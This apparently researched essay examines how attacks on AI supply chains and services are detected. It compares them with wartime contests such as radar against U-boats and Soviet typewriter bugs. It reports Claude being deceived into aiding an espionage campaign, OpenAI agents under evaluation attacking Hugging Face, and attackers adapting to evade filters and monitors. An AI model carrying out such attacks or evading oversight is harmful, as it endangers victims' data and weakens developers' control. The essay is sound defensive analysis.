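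Model repositories have a different problem, because people treat popularity as a sign of safety. A fake OpenAI release in May, which copied the company's Privacy Filter, reportedly had 244,000 downloads. That number was probably inflated, but it may still have persuaded real people to trust the file. Defenders could also use such a sudden jump as a warning, since few new uploads from unknown accounts gain users that quickly.

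The five malicious models that Düzgün's scan found in November lasted days rather than hours. They came from little-known accounts, unlike the LiteLLM releases, so fewer people were probably examining them.

### Running services leave less for outsiders to find

Anyone can download a public package or model and inspect it, but an attack on a running service leaves most of its traces in private logs, so detecting it depends mainly on the provider and the victim.

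Anthropic detected the espionage campaign run largely through Claude in mid-September 2025. According to its report, the hackers had persuaded Claude that it was helping with legitimate security tests, but their sustained activity eventually led to their detection. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations. This supports the case for monitoring accounts over time as well as checking single requests, because the requests were more suspicious together than individually.

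The bans cut the group off from those Claude accounts, but they couldn't recover data it had already taken from the few organisations it had breached, or end any access it still had to their networks. Those organisations had to remove any remaining access themselves, and they could start only once they knew about the breach.

AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. Hugging Face could protect its own systems during that week, but it had no control over the agents. AI developers therefore need to monitor what leaves their test systems as carefully as what enters them.

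In a third case, an attack on a service continued for months with no visible sign. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to many companies that host AI models. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* describes how the industrial security company Dragos tested whether anyone was reading those requests. Between July and November, Dragos sent about two million prompts containing web links and login details, then watched for anyone using them. Each link or login appeared in only one prompt, so any use of it proved that someone had read that prompt.

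The earliest breach Dragos found began in mid-July. Attackers used planted AWS keys for tens of thousands of requests and read prompts that customers had marked not to be stored. OpenRouter, which says nobody breached its own systems, removed three hosting companies and warned customers who might have been affected. It also took 125 services, some only as a precaution, off its no-storage list until they pass new checks. The attackers were still using planted secrets shortly before the story appeared.

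Planted secrets largely avoid the false alarms that make rare attacks hard to detect. An honest person has no reason to use a login that appears only in one fake prompt, so the false-positive rate is close to zero, and nearly every alarm is real even if only one prompt in a million is stolen. However, the method detects only thieves who use the stolen logins. Someone who read prompts for business secrets and ignored the login details would not set off any alarm. A careful thief could also learn to recognise the planted prompts.

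### The incidents side by side

| Incident | What attackers entered or misused | First known sign, and who noticed | Time to detection | Time to removal | What attackers could keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | LiteLLM's access to PyPI | A user's computer ran out of memory | At most 3 hours after release | 40 minutes to 3 hours until quarantine | Credentials from infected computers |
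| LiteLLM, October 2026 | LiteLLM's GitHub accounts and release system | Security companies reportedly spotted the release | 11 days after the break-in, and reportedly 6 minutes after release | About 100 minutes on PyPI, over 2.5 hours for Docker images | Credentials from infected computers |
| Five models on Hugging Face, November 2026 | Public model pages the attackers created themselves | Düzgün's scan found suspicious files | Up to 5 days after upload | About a week at most | Files already downloaded, and a copy on another site |
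| AI hosting companies, July to November 2026 | Customers' prompts | Dragos saw someone use planted secrets | During a test lasting about four months | Months until OpenRouter dropped three hosts | Copied prompts and any keys in them |
| Claude espionage campaign, 2025 | Claude accounts, used against about 30 targets | Anthropic noticed sustained suspicious activity | Unknown, since Anthropic gave no start date | Ten days of account bans | Data from the organisations breached |

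The quickest detections in the table are all of public packages, which outsiders can examine as soon as they appear. Even for these, detection time depends on whether it is measured from the release or the break-in. The October attack was detected six minutes after the release but 11 days after the break-in. LiteLLM's customers could act only after the release, but LiteLLM could have prevented it by noticing the intrusion at any time in those 11 days.

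Attackers could keep something valuable in every case, so quick removal alone did not fully contain any of these attacks. This seems to be a general pattern, at least for attacks aimed at theft. Quick removal would work better against an attack that needed continued access. For example, if a malicious model gave bad answers only while connected to its supplier, disconnecting it would end most of the harm.

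The victims of these attacks were rarely the first to notice them. The exception was the LiteLLM user in March, who noticed because the attackers made a mistake. Mandiant's clients found 52% of intrusions themselves in 2025, but the comparison isn't fair, because outsiders can see far more of a supply-chain attack than of an intrusion into a private network. A company that relies on others to notice attacks should at least make sure it receives their warnings quickly.

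### What cases leave out

Early accounts of an incident can be wrong. On the first day, LiteLLM suspected that the October intruder had entered its internal system through a recently patched software flaw and found the tokens in its logs. Two days later, Jensen and Wang concluded that the intruder had used the master key from May, and warned that some of the company's earlier statements were inaccurate or incomplete. Other companies relying on the first explanation would have installed a patch instead of looking for old keys they had forgotten to revoke.

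The later accounts are also limited, because victims write them about their own failures, usually with no outside check, and parts of the record may be missing. Help Net Security reports that the October intruder used a third engineer's account to delete records of the release process. Estimates of how long attackers were inside are therefore better treated as minimums.

The biggest gap in this record is attacks that nobody noticed, because investigators can't reconstruct them. A bug exposed the March malware, and Dragos found the theft of prompts by looking for it with two million fake ones. Neither discovery shows how many similar attacks are still running, but both suggest that some could be.

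Attacks that defenders stop early are also missing, because companies seldom publish long accounts of failed attempts. LiteLLM's approval rules blocked the October intruder's first attempt to change the release system, but this is public only because the intruder found another way in. If the intruder had given up then, or if someone had revoked the owner's token that day, there might have been no malicious release and no post-mortem.

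## A historical race between detection and evasion: radar and submarines, 1942 to 1944

The attacks on AI software and services involved at most two rounds of attack and response, and the attackers have published nothing about their side. A longer contest, with surviving records from both sides, took place in the Bay of Biscay, off western France, during the Second World War. German submarines were attacking convoys carrying supplies across the Atlantic to Britain, and Allied aircraft searched the bay for the submarines. The aircraft correspond to a monitoring system, and the submarine crews to attackers trying to evade it.

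The submarines sailed from ports in occupied France, so they had to cross the Bay of Biscay on the way out and again on the way home. McCue (1990), in *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay*, explains that the British wanted to patrol a zone too wide to cross under water. A submerged submarine ran on batteries and had to come up to recharge them with its diesel engines, so every crossing exposed it for some hours.

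### Moves and delays

By December 1941, submarines in the bay surfaced only at night. Airborne radar with a wavelength of about 1.5 metres could find them in the dark but lost them in the last mile, because it couldn't switch from sending to receiving fast enough to catch an echo from so close. Humphrey Leigh, a British squadron leader, solved this with a searchlight mounted under the aircraft. He had started work on it outside official channels in autumn 1940, and aircraft began using it with radar in June 1942, or possibly May.

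The Germans answered with Metox, a receiver that warned a submarine's crew of radar signals. Such a receiver has an advantage over the radar because the signal only has to reach the submarine, while the echo also has to travel back, spreading out again. Doubling the distance cuts the signal at the submarine to a quarter and the echo at the aircraft to a sixteenth. A good receiver should therefore detect the aircraft first, giving the submarine time to dive.

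In early 1943, the Allies introduced radar with a wavelength of 10 centimetres, which the German Metox receiver couldn't pick up. The Germans eventually responded with another receiver, Naxos. From early 1944, they also fitted submarines with snorkels, tubes that let the boats run their diesel engines just below the surface.

| New method | In use from | Answer | Working in the field from | Response lag |
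|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied night search with metre-wave radar and searchlight | June 1942 | Metox | July to September 1942 | 1 to 3 months |
| German Metox receiver | July to September 1942 | 10-cm radar | February 1943 | 5 to 7 months |
| Allied 10-cm radar | February 1943 | Improved Naxos | February to April 1944 | 12 to 14 months |
| German snorkel | February 1944 | No reliable answer from the air | Not before the war ended in May 1945 | At least 15 months |

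Some dates are ranges because the sources disagree. McCue gives both July and September for the first Metox sets, and most submarines had one by December. *Employment of Search Radar in Relations to Enemy Countermeasures* (Sternhell and Thorndike, 1946) dates the first really effective 10-cm receivers to April 1944. *Technical Intelligence From Allied Communications Intelligence*, by the US Navy codebreaking unit OP-20-G, credits the improvement to a new antenna that the Naxos receiver got in February.

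The Allies answered Metox fairly quickly because they had started work on 10-cm radar long before they needed it. Its key component was almost three years old when the radar went into use over the bay. Even so, according to an account from the Signals Museum, the work suffered from "unnecessary digressions", such as demands for extra features and a fruitless plan to fit the radar to a particular bomber.

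McCue's monthly data show how much these moves mattered. Wartime analysts measured search by the area that a perfect searcher would have had to cover each hour to make the same number of sightings:

search rate = sightings × area of the bay / (submarines present × flying hours)

The rates below are this reference's own calculation from his figures, with the bay taken as 130,000 square miles.

| Period | Situation | Sightings | Square miles per hour |
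|---|---|---|---|
| June to August 1942 | Searchlight and metre-wave radar | 83 | 235 |
| December 1942 to January 1943 | Metox on most submarines | 24 | 60 |
| April to June 1943 | 10-cm radar | 210 | 185 |
| October 1943 to January 1944 | Early Naxos, and submarines mostly submerged | 56 | 32 |

Longer days could explain a small part of the difference, since the high rates are from spring and summer and the low ones from autumn and winter. McCue found that day length accounted for 14% of the variation, and large swings remained after he adjusted for the season.

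The lowest rate was due in large part to a change of tactics. In mid-1943, Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, ordered them to stay submerged as much as possible, and soon afterwards he recalled some and delayed others. Sightings fell from 81 in July to 7 in August. He could radio such an order to submarines already at sea, whereas a new receiver took months to build and fit. But staying submerged made the crossing much slower. By wartime estimates, a submarine that spent 21 hours on the surface could cross in 42 hours, while one that spent only 13 hours on the surface needed 125.

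Snorkels gave more protection than trials suggested. Sternhell and Thorndike report that in trials the radar's search rate was 75% to 95% lower against a snorkel than against a surfaced submarine, even though the crews knew roughly where to look. Between November 1944 and March 1945, aircraft flew 19,360 hours in an area near the British Isles and made only 16 night sightings and brief radar contacts. They effectively searched a strip of sea about 1% as wide as they would have for surfaced submarines. But snorkelling submarines were slow and had to stay in fairly small areas, where ships had a better chance of finding them.

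### Seven months of wrong answers

About half of the German delay in countering 10-cm radar passed before the navy identified the threat, although two good clues appeared in March 1943. On 7 March, a submarine commander reported a new kind of radar and called Metox useless. That month, the German air force also recovered an intact 10-cm set from a bomber that had crashed at Rotterdam, and its scientists soon worked out how the set operated. The submarine command didn't accept until September that aircraft were using such radar against submarines. McCue cites American analysts who suspected a "criminal lack of liaison" between the technical staffs of the air force and the navy.

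Meanwhile, the navy's experts worked through several other theories, which OP-20-G followed in decoded German messages. They first thought that the radar signals had become inaudible in the operator's headphones, so they added a visual indicator to Metox. The indicator happened to pick up signals of that kind from some Allied aircraft in the Mediterranean, and the experts apparently believed for about two months that they had solved the problem. They then suspected infra-red detectors and covered submarines with special paint. In August, they decided that aircraft were homing in on emissions from Metox itself and banned it. In November, they banned its replacement for the same reason, although it gave off only about a twenty-fifth as much radiation.

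The Germans were also misled when their receivers detected nothing. One commander reported two night attacks by aircraft "without radar", evidently because his receiver had picked up nothing. According to McCue, the navy tried an early 10-cm receiver in May 1943, but it was too insensitive to detect any signals, and the Germans concluded that no such radar was in use. The British added to the confusion by planting false evidence for the infra-red theory.

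The Germans also changed tactics before they understood the problem. In April 1943, Dönitz told submarines to cross the bay on the surface by day and fight off aircraft with their guns, but the guns weren't good enough. Aircraft sank 44 submarines in the bay between January 1942 and January 1944, 34 of them between February and September 1943, when the new radar was in use but the German navy hadn't recognised it. The radar was one cause of these losses. The daylight crossings also gave aircraft more targets, and aircrews had learned to set their depth charges to explode nearer the surface.

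The Germans responded more quickly to the next new radar. In January 1944, a bomber carrying a 3-cm set crashed in Berlin. The Germans assumed that the Allies would eventually use this radar against submarines and started work on a receiver at once. They had an antenna for 3-cm signals in service by May, before the Allies had achieved much with the radar at sea. The comparison suggests that the long delay in 1943 was due as much to a failure to share and believe information as to technical difficulty.

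### What the warning receivers achieved

The Allies, by contrast, overestimated the threat from Naxos. The first Naxos sets were crude portable units the crew carried up through the conning tower each time the submarine surfaced. But when reports of Naxos reached Allied aircrews in December 1943, many believed it had made their radar useless, and several squadrons switched their radar off completely.

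Sternhell and Thorndike checked this belief against the results of night flying over the bay from October 1943 to January 1944. They expected 149 submarine contacts, based on earlier months.

| Outcome | Number | Share of expected contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Crew sighted the submarine | 46 | 31% |
| Radar contact vanished before a sighting | 65 | 44% |
| No contact | 38 | 25% |

Even if Naxos caused the whole shortfall, it prevented at most 69% of sightings. Radar normally searched several times as much sea per hour as the human eye, so a squadron that switched its radar off could easily lose more sightings than Naxos would have prevented. Many of the vanished contacts were also partial successes, because they had forced a submarine to dive.

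The true effect of Naxos was probably smaller. One group of aircraft without searchlights made one sighting out of an expected 25, perhaps because its crews were inexperienced. Without that group, the loss falls to 64%. More importantly, OP-20-G judged Naxos almost useless until the new antenna arrived in February, after this period, because its warning range was so short. If so, much of the shortfall must have come from other causes, such as the order to stay submerged.

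McCue's model of the search predicted that Naxos would cut sightings to 32% of the usual number, and the observed figure was 31%. He treats this match as confirmation, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because he assumed that Naxos could detect an aircraft 15 miles away. German prisoners put the range of early sets at 8 to 10 miles, and with those ranges his formula gives between 45% and 53%.

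British Coastal Command had handled a similar fear much better in September 1941, when some people suspected that submarines were already picking up its radar. It ordered aircraft off the French coast to turn their radar off in alternate weeks. The aircraft made 3 contacts in 528 hours with radar off and 8 in 541 hours with it on. If radar had made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would still have occurred about 12% of the time, so the test didn't prove that radar helped. But the test did show that there was no good reason to stop using radar, and it required few resources.

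Figures from the Caribbean also raise doubts about Metox. Around Trinidad, aircraft using radar found nearly twice as many submarines per hour as aircraft without radar. If Metox had given reliable warning, the aircraft using radar should have found fewer.

| Trinidad area | Contacts per 1,000 hours without radar | Contacts per 1,000 hours with radar |
|---|---|---|
| August 1942 | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| September to November 1942 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
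| December 1942 to January 1943 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Whole period | 2.4 | 4.5 |

Sternhell and Thorndike suggest that Metox may have worked in the bay mainly by restoring submarine crews' confidence. The searchlight had frightened crews into surfacing by day, which was more dangerous, and Metox encouraged them to go back to surfacing at night. McCue thinks the receiver itself did more than this account suggests. He points out that the wartime analysts had underestimated how many submarines were in the bay, and his model fits the winter of 1942 to 1943 very well if it assumes that Metox worked.

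The monthly Trinidad figures in the table give him a little support. Radar's advantage disappeared in December and January, by which time most submarines had Metox. But aircraft with radar made only four contacts in those two months, so this could easily be chance, and nobody has settled how much Metox achieved.

### The value of a device that can be beaten

The 10-cm radar was bound to be beatable, because the right receiver can detect any radar. McCue argues that such a device can still be useful for a while, because the other side needs time to realise that it exists, debate what it is and field a countermeasure. The physicist Herbert York called the belief that a new weapon will bring a permanent advantage the "fallacy of the last move". McCue gives the name "fallacy of the second-to-last move" to the opposite mistake of concluding that an innovation isn't worth having because somebody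 will eventually counter it. In the Bay of Biscay, a series of temporary advantages had the same effect as a permanent one.

The patrols also took less work than building the submarines they sank. McCue estimates that they took about 78,000 hours of work for each submarine sunk, not counting the work of building the aircraft. Building a submarine took between 250,000 and 800,000 hours.

However, the patrols helped mostly by keeping submarines under water rather than by sinking them. Submerged submarines moved slowly and lost time they could have spent attacking convoys. In McCue's model of the whole campaign, the Germans would have sunk only seven more merchant ships, out of about 1,700, if they had fielded Naxos in April 1943 instead of October. They would have sunk 85 more if their submarines had submerged only as much as they did in mid-1942, and 115 more if they had crossed entirely on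 the surface. These results come from a model, but they suggest that a detector can help more by making its targets cautious than by catching them.

False alarms added to that caution. A warning receiver can't distinguish an aircraft that has found the submarine from one that will miss it. McCue calculates, again using the 15-mile range, that a submarine crossing the bay with Naxos could expect 3.2 false alarms and 0.47 real ones, a ratio of about seven to one. Each emergency dive used battery power that took about half an hour on the surface to replace. A commander who ignored the alarms risked being sunk, but diving at every one added about an hour and a half to some 13 hours of exposure on the surface.

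False contacts disrupted the aircraft much less, because the crew had to fly the patrol anyway. This is probably one reason German decoys, such as balloons carrying foil strips, achieved little. While Metox was in use, the Allies briefly tried sending out radar-like signals over a wide area to make submarines dive unnecessarily, and the trial showed some promise.

### Larger convoys

The Allies also found that they could protect ships without finding submarines, by sailing them in larger convoys. This came from operational research, which used quantitative methods to get more out of existing equipment. According to the naval history blog Naval Gazing, British researchers compared convoys of different sizes and found that an attack sank about the same number of ships whatever the convoy's size, so a larger convoy lost a smaller share of its ships. A large convoy was also only slightly easier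 to find than a small one.

Suppose that 120 ships sail either as four convoys of 30 or as one convoy of 120. Each convoy has a 20% chance of being attacked, and an attack sinks three ships. On average, the four small convoys lose 2.4 ships in total and the large one loses 0.6. These numbers are invented, but they show how larger convoys can reduce losses without anyone detecting a submarine sooner.

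Escorts also protect larger convoys better. *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack* (Lloyd, MacKay and Price, 2025) explains that a convoy with four times as many ships covers four times the area but has only twice the perimeter. If it also has four times as many escorts, each mile of perimeter has twice as many, which makes it harder for a submarine to get inside.

The case for large convoys assumed that submarines would keep attacking in the same way. The most admired German commanders slipped through the escorts and attacked individual ships at close range, which limited how many each could sink. The Royal Navy's researchers worried that submarines might instead stay outside the escorts and fire long-range torpedoes into the convoy. Larger convoys would then take more hits, and the case for them would fail. Lloyd and colleagues simulated this tactic with a model based on two convoy battles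 from the winter of 1942 to 1943. They concluded that it would have greatly increased sinkings but would not have changed who won. The Germans never adopted it, partly because they had no comparable research and partly because their propaganda celebrated individual aces.

### How much carries over to software

None of these sources compares the campaign with AI systems, so the comparisons here are this reference's own. McCue does note that software engineers, unlike weapon designers, can build and test cheap prototypes. The biggest difference between the campaign and attacks on AI systems is speed. The Germans may have needed 14 months to counter 10-cm radar, about seven to recognise it and seven to produce a good receiver. An attacker who finds a way around a filter can use it the same day. Recognition is faster too, because a user whose request is refused knows immediately that something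 blocked it. Submarine crews got no such signal, and those who learned most about the new radar often didn't survive to report it.

A filter that works only until attackers understand it should therefore stay useful for a much shorter time than the 10-cm radar did. It could still be useful for a while, since the automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers took months to develop. But defenders gain less from the speed of software than attackers do, because they still have to wait for customers to install fixes. Their nearest equivalent to Dönitz's radioed orders is to withdraw some of an assistant's permissions. A company can do this within minutes and restore the permissions once it has a better defense, though the assistant will be less useful in the meantime.

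A submarine fleet also lost far more from each failure than someone attacking an AI model does. Each sinking meant losing a trained crew and a boat that had taken months to build, so even a brief Allied advantage did lasting damage. A blocked prompt costs a fraction of a cent, and the attacker can try again. McCue's argument for temporary advantages is therefore weak for jailbreaks, unless each detection also deprives the attacker of something hard to replace. It is stronger for an espionage group that has spent months getting into a supplier's build system, because that group may have few other ways in.

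AI defenders have almost the same problem as the German navy, which failed to learn what the air force knew. Faster software doesn't help much when a warning hasn't reached the right people. Researchers had demonstrated hidden instructions in model templates 16 months before criminals used them on Hugging Face, and the usual scanners still missed them. When attackers compromised LiteLLM for the second time, security companies reportedly spotted the malicious release more than an hour before LiteLLM learned of it.

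A company could easily repeat the squadrons' mistake. If it reads that adaptive attackers beat its filter 90% of the time, it might conclude that the filter is worthless, even though many attackers never adapt. It would do better to measure what the filter still catches, as Coastal Command did with its radar. The filter won't always be worth keeping, because it can also disrupt legitimate use. Some of the detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested cut an agent's ordinary work by almost half, whereas aircrews using radar could still search by eye.

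False alarms made submarines in the bay spend extra time on the surface. In software, including AI deployments, they mostly burden the defender's staff, and an attacker can add to that burden by setting off alarms on purpose, much as the Allies did with false radar signals. Planted secrets like those Dragos used can shift some of the burden back to the attacker, because thieves who know that some stolen keys are traps have to hesitate before using any of them.

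The convoy result applies only where something limits the damage from a single attack. Companies that use the same supplier can share the cost of good monitoring, as ships in a convoy shared escorts. But the losses from a malicious update grow with the number of customers who install it, as losses would have grown with the number of ships under the torpedo tactic that the Germans never tried. Keys that expire within an hour and assistants with narrow permissions partly restore the limit by reducing what an attacker gains from each customer, even when nobody notices the attack.

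## Historical surveillance of supply routes and equipment

In the Bay of Biscay, aircraft protected supplies by hunting the submarines that attacked them. Monitoring went wrong in two later cases of contested logistics, which means moving supplies while an opponent tries to find, stop or corrupt them. In Laos, the United States used thousands of sensors to find and bomb an enemy supply route, but greatly overestimated the damage. In Moscow, American inspectors checked their own embassy but missed Soviet listening devices inside its typewriters. These two hand-picked cases can suggest mechanisms to look for in AI supply chains, but can't show how common they are.

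### From a passing truck to an air strike

North Vietnam sent troops and supplies to the war in South Vietnam along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads, paths and rivers through the jungle of southern Laos. From 1968 to 1973, in Operation Igloo White, the United States tried to watch the trail electronically. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), an official Air Force history, traces the idea to Defence Secretary Robert McNamara, who decided in 1966 that bombing North Vietnam wasn't working.

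Aircraft planted sensors in strings along known roads. Seismic sensors stuck in the ground like darts and detected vibrations from trucks or footsteps, while acoustic sensors hung in the trees and picked up sound. Both types sent radio signals to an aircraft circling overhead, which relayed them to a computer centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand. Analysts there used the order and timing of the signals to work out a convoy's speed and direction. Strike aircraft then searched for the convoy or bombed where the analysts expected it to be.

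Suppose a convoy passes one string of sensors at 20:00 and another, three miles further on, at 20:15. It is travelling at 12 miles an hour, so it should reach a river crossing six miles past the second string at 20:45. Aircraft can bomb the crossing at that time without seeing a truck, but if the drivers stop for 15 minutes on the way, the bombs will hit an empty crossing. General Alton Slay, who ran operations for the Seventh Air Force, doubted that anyone could prove this kind of night strike had destroyed a single truck.

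The Americans dropped about 20,000 sensors in Laos. According to Nalty, the system cost $1.68 billion to set up, plus $450 million for laser-guided bombs and changes to aircraft, and about $200 million a year to run. Elsewhere he gives at least $2 billion for the whole period, which would be nearer $400 million a year. Some accounts give $1 billion a year, which may include the air strikes. Those cost about $18 million a week, or nearly $950 million a year.

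### Sensors only on known roads

Batteries lasted about 30 days in early sensors and about 45 in improved ones. If all 20,000 sensors had lasted 45 days and the Air Force had deployed them evenly over five years, about 500 would have been working at any one time. The real number may have been higher, because operators could switch later models off between checks to save power. Even so, the number was small for a supply network that, according to Nalty, may eventually have included 12,000 miles of roads and trails.

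Knowing where to put the sensors was a bigger problem. They could monitor only known roads, and every dry season reconnaissance turned up parts of the trail that the Americans hadn't known about. After North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and artillery in March 1972, General Lucius Clay, who commanded the Pacific Air Forces, asked how his analysts had missed so much equipment. One of them, C. V. Sturdevant, replied that much of it might have come at least part of the way by unknown roads. He blamed the assumption that the sensors covered the road network, rather than the sensors themselves. A scanner for AI models has a similar weakness if it checks only the places where attackers have hidden things before.

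The sensors had picked up unusual traffic before the invasion, as an Air Force intelligence officer told Congress. But the number and size of the convoys didn't show that North Vietnam was planning a full-scale invasion instead of its usual infiltration.

The North Vietnamese also countered the sensors they knew about. General Dinh Duc Thieu said they could tell when an aircraft was planting sensors, because it dived at a shallower angle than a bomber and the objects seemed to fall more slowly. Troops could then search the area and destroy the sensors, avoid them or play recordings of truck noise. A false signal could do the Americans more harm than a missing one, since it might send aircraft to bomb empty jungle.

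American routines helped the North Vietnamese too. Daytime patrols returned to base in the late afternoon, when the ground crews changed shifts, and the slow gunships that hunted trucks at night couldn't safely arrive until dark. The North Vietnamese ran convoys in the gap. The Air Force also bombed mostly the same choke points every dry season, so the North Vietnamese knew where to station repair crews and anti-aircraft guns.

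### How the trail kept working

The North Vietnamese were defending a supply chain on the trail, so their methods are also relevant to resilience. When bombs cut a road, crews repaired it or drivers took a bypass. Workers covered roads with canopies of vines, fresh branches and potted plants, and built crude bridges just below the surface of streams. By January 1973, trucks could drive the length of the trail under cover except where they crossed water. Fuel travelled separately, through about 1,000 miles of pipeline and in drums that floated down rivers. Drivers could abandon their trucks during air attacks, because North Vietnam's allies would replace the trucks and drivers who knew the trail were harder to replace.

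North Vietnam also had plenty of spare imports to replace cargo lost on the trail. Thomas Thayer, who ran the Pentagon office that analysed the war, suggested that only about 5% of the country's imports started down the trail, and that more than two-thirds of this reached the battlefield. If exactly two-thirds arrived, North Vietnam was delivering about 3.3% of its imports. If the Americans had destroyed 80% of each shipment, it could have delivered the same amount by sending about 17% of its imports, though it might not have had enough trucks and drivers.

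North Vietnam could also choose when to fight. If supplies ran short, its troops in the South could avoid battle until more arrived. The invasion of 1972 removed that option by committing them to months of heavy fighting. In Nalty's view, bombing supply lines did much more harm then, because troops were using up supplies too quickly to wait for replacements.

A company can build similar slack into an AI deployment. If its assistant can run for a week on last month's packages, the company has time to check an update before installing it. A company with a second model ready can withdraw the first as soon as it suspects a backdoor.

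But extra routes help much less against tampering. The Americans were mostly trying to destroy supplies, so whatever got through was still useful to North Vietnam. A software package that has been tampered with can arrive on time and then steal passwords. Using five suppliers instead of one protects a company if a supplier fails, but it also gives an attacker five places to insert malicious code.

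### Counting trucks instead of supplies

The Seventh Air Force claimed that aircraft had destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks over four dry seasons. Nalty reports that North Vietnam acquired fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 to 1970, or under 18,000 altogether. Some accounts give 6,000 as the total for all three years, which would make the claims look even less plausible. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because pilots could damage the same truck several times between repairs, and the claims continue into 1972, after imports had risen.

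But even the figures for trucks destroyed, which exclude damaged ones, were implausible. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed 12,368 trucks in 1970, although it estimated that only 3,375 were operating on the trail in southern Laos, and the CIA thought North Vietnam had about 6,000 in total. The Defense Intelligence Agency used lower estimates of losses, yet its computer model still showed North Vietnam running out of trucks 14 times in 1969.

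Part of the problem was that analysts had little evidence of damage beyond counts of explosions, and an explosion in the jungle at night might have been a truck, a fuel drum or something else. The CIA discounted the Air Force's claims by as much as 75%. Applied to all 46,000 trucks, that discount would leave 11,500, or about 2,900 a season. This is much more consistent with the imports, although it doesn't prove that the CIA's figure was right.

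Some evidence supports the Air Force. Later writers cite *Aerial Interdiction* (Mark, 1994), by another Air Force historian, for a correlation between the number of trucks North Vietnam imported and the number American pilots claimed. If North Vietnam was ordering trucks to replace its losses, the claims probably rose and fell with the real damage. They could still have been far too high, because claims that were always four times the true number would correlate perfectly with it.

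The imports may also have risen because North Vietnam was preparing in 1971 to invade. Nalty points out that its orders for trucks jumped that year. Of the trucks the Soviet Union supplied, 80% arrived at least six weeks before the invasion. North Vietnam's total imports almost tripled that year, far more than it needed to replace its losses on the trail.

Estimates of the supplies lost on the trail disagree just as much.

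| Who made the estimate | Share of supplies |
|---|---|
| American claims | 80% destroyed |
| Thayer | Less than a third lost |
| Vietnamese accounts | About 15% lost |
| George Keegan, Seventh Air Force intelligence chief, 1968–69 | Perhaps 10% to 15% impeded |

The Vietnamese had reasons to play down their losses, but Keegan's agreement makes their low figures more believable, because he had no obvious reason to understate his own side's success. However, he was relying on memory, and "impeded" doesn't mean quite the same as "lost".

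Herman Gilster, who analysed the campaign for the Air Force, made the best case that the bombing had worked. He argued that the cargo getting through had fallen sharply in the later campaigns, and that North Vietnam may have invaded in 1972 because its stocks in the South would soon be too low to keep fighting. That explanation for the invasion is possible, but supporters of the bombing could equally have taken the absence of an invasion as a sign of success, so the invasion is weak evidence either way.

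The campaign was meant to reduce the flow of men and supplies enough to disrupt North Vietnam's plans, so what mattered was how much reached the South, which even an accurate count of trucks would not have measured. The Air Force could have learned something about this by bombing a stretch of road only in alternate weeks, as Coastal Command had done with its radar, and comparing how many trucks passed the sensors beyond it each week. Unknown bypasses would have made the comparison less reliable, but it would still have been better evidence than explosions.

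A security team makes the same mistake if it judges its filter by the number of attacks blocked. That number rises when attackers send more crude attempts, even if just as many well-made ones get through. The team can learn more by sending harmless test attacks of its own and counting how many reach their target, although it can test only the methods it has thought of.

### Where the sensors worked

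Sensors did better at Khe Sanh, an American marine base that North Vietnamese troops besieged in early 1968. The Americans planted 316 sensors in 44 strings around the base, and the marines credited them with 40% of the intelligence available to the centre that directed fire. In a test the following year, American forces used 56 sensors against teams laying mines and booby traps in South Vietnam, and vehicle losses reportedly fell by half in the first month. One month is weak evidence, since losses could have fallen by chance or the teams could have moved elsewhere.

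Both tasks were probably easier than watching the trail. At Khe Sanh, the Americans knew where the enemy was heading, had a fairly small area to cover and could respond quickly. Almost anything moving towards the base was likely to be hostile, so false alarms should have been less of a problem. When commanders later discussed using sensors to monitor a ceasefire, Clay doubted that the sensors could distinguish friendly, enemy and neutral traffic. Nalty thinks sensors might work better in open country such as the Sinai desert.

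For AI systems, this suggests putting alarms where legitimate activity is rare and someone can respond immediately, such as on changes to LiteLLM's release rules.

Software supply chains differ from the Ho Chi Minh Trail in ways that help both defenders and attackers. A package registry can scan every upload because each one has to pass through it, whereas the Americans had to guess where the roads were. But North Vietnam needed to get thousands of truckloads through, while an attacker may need only one malicious update.

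### Listening devices in the embassy's typewriters

From about 1976 to 1984, Soviet intelligence collected text from IBM Selectric typewriters at the American embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad as staff typed on them. The tampered equipment was on the Americans' own desks, whereas in Laos they couldn't see most of what they were looking for. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012) tells the story for the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and intercepts those of other countries. The NSA called its search for the tampered equipment Project GUNMAN.

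Each device sat inside a metal bar that ran along the typewriter. It sensed the movements that selected each character and sent the results in short radio bursts to a listening post nearby. Encrypting the document later did not protect it, because the Soviets already had the text.

The devices were most likely installed while Soviet customs held the typewriters in transit to the embassy or consulate. NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could have fitted one in half an hour. Investigators found no sign that an American had helped.

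American inspection teams missed the devices for about eight years.

| What inspectors did | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Looked for unexplained radio signals, often with equipment dating from the 1950s | The bursts were too short for older equipment to register, and were in the same frequency band as Soviet television |
| Visited the building to search for devices | The Soviets could switch the devices off remotely during a visit |
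| Used detectors that find hidden electronics by their response to a radio signal | The devices filtered out the response that these detectors looked for |
| X-rayed the motor and some power components of typewriters in 1978 | Most of the devices then in place ran on batteries and left those parts unchanged |

The Soviets had evidently studied how the Americans inspected buildings and designed the devices to evade those inspections. In the terms used for AI filters, this was an adaptive attack. They also improved the devices through five versions, and the last typewriters arrived in January 1984.

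In 1978, American inspectors found an antenna in the embassy's chimney, but nobody worked out what it was for. Before GUNMAN, the United States believed that the Soviets were using only microphones against the embassy. Even during the search, many NSA staff expected to find devices in the cipher machines, not in ordinary typewriters.

### A warning from an ally and a search of everything

The search began because another government found a Soviet device in its embassy's equipment. Maneki doesn't name the country, but Crypto Museum identifies it as France, which found the device in a teleprinter at its Moscow embassy in January 1983. The NSA learned of it in August and sent people to examine it. They reasoned that the Soviets wouldn't have developed something so sophisticated for a single use, and that the American embassy was an obvious target.

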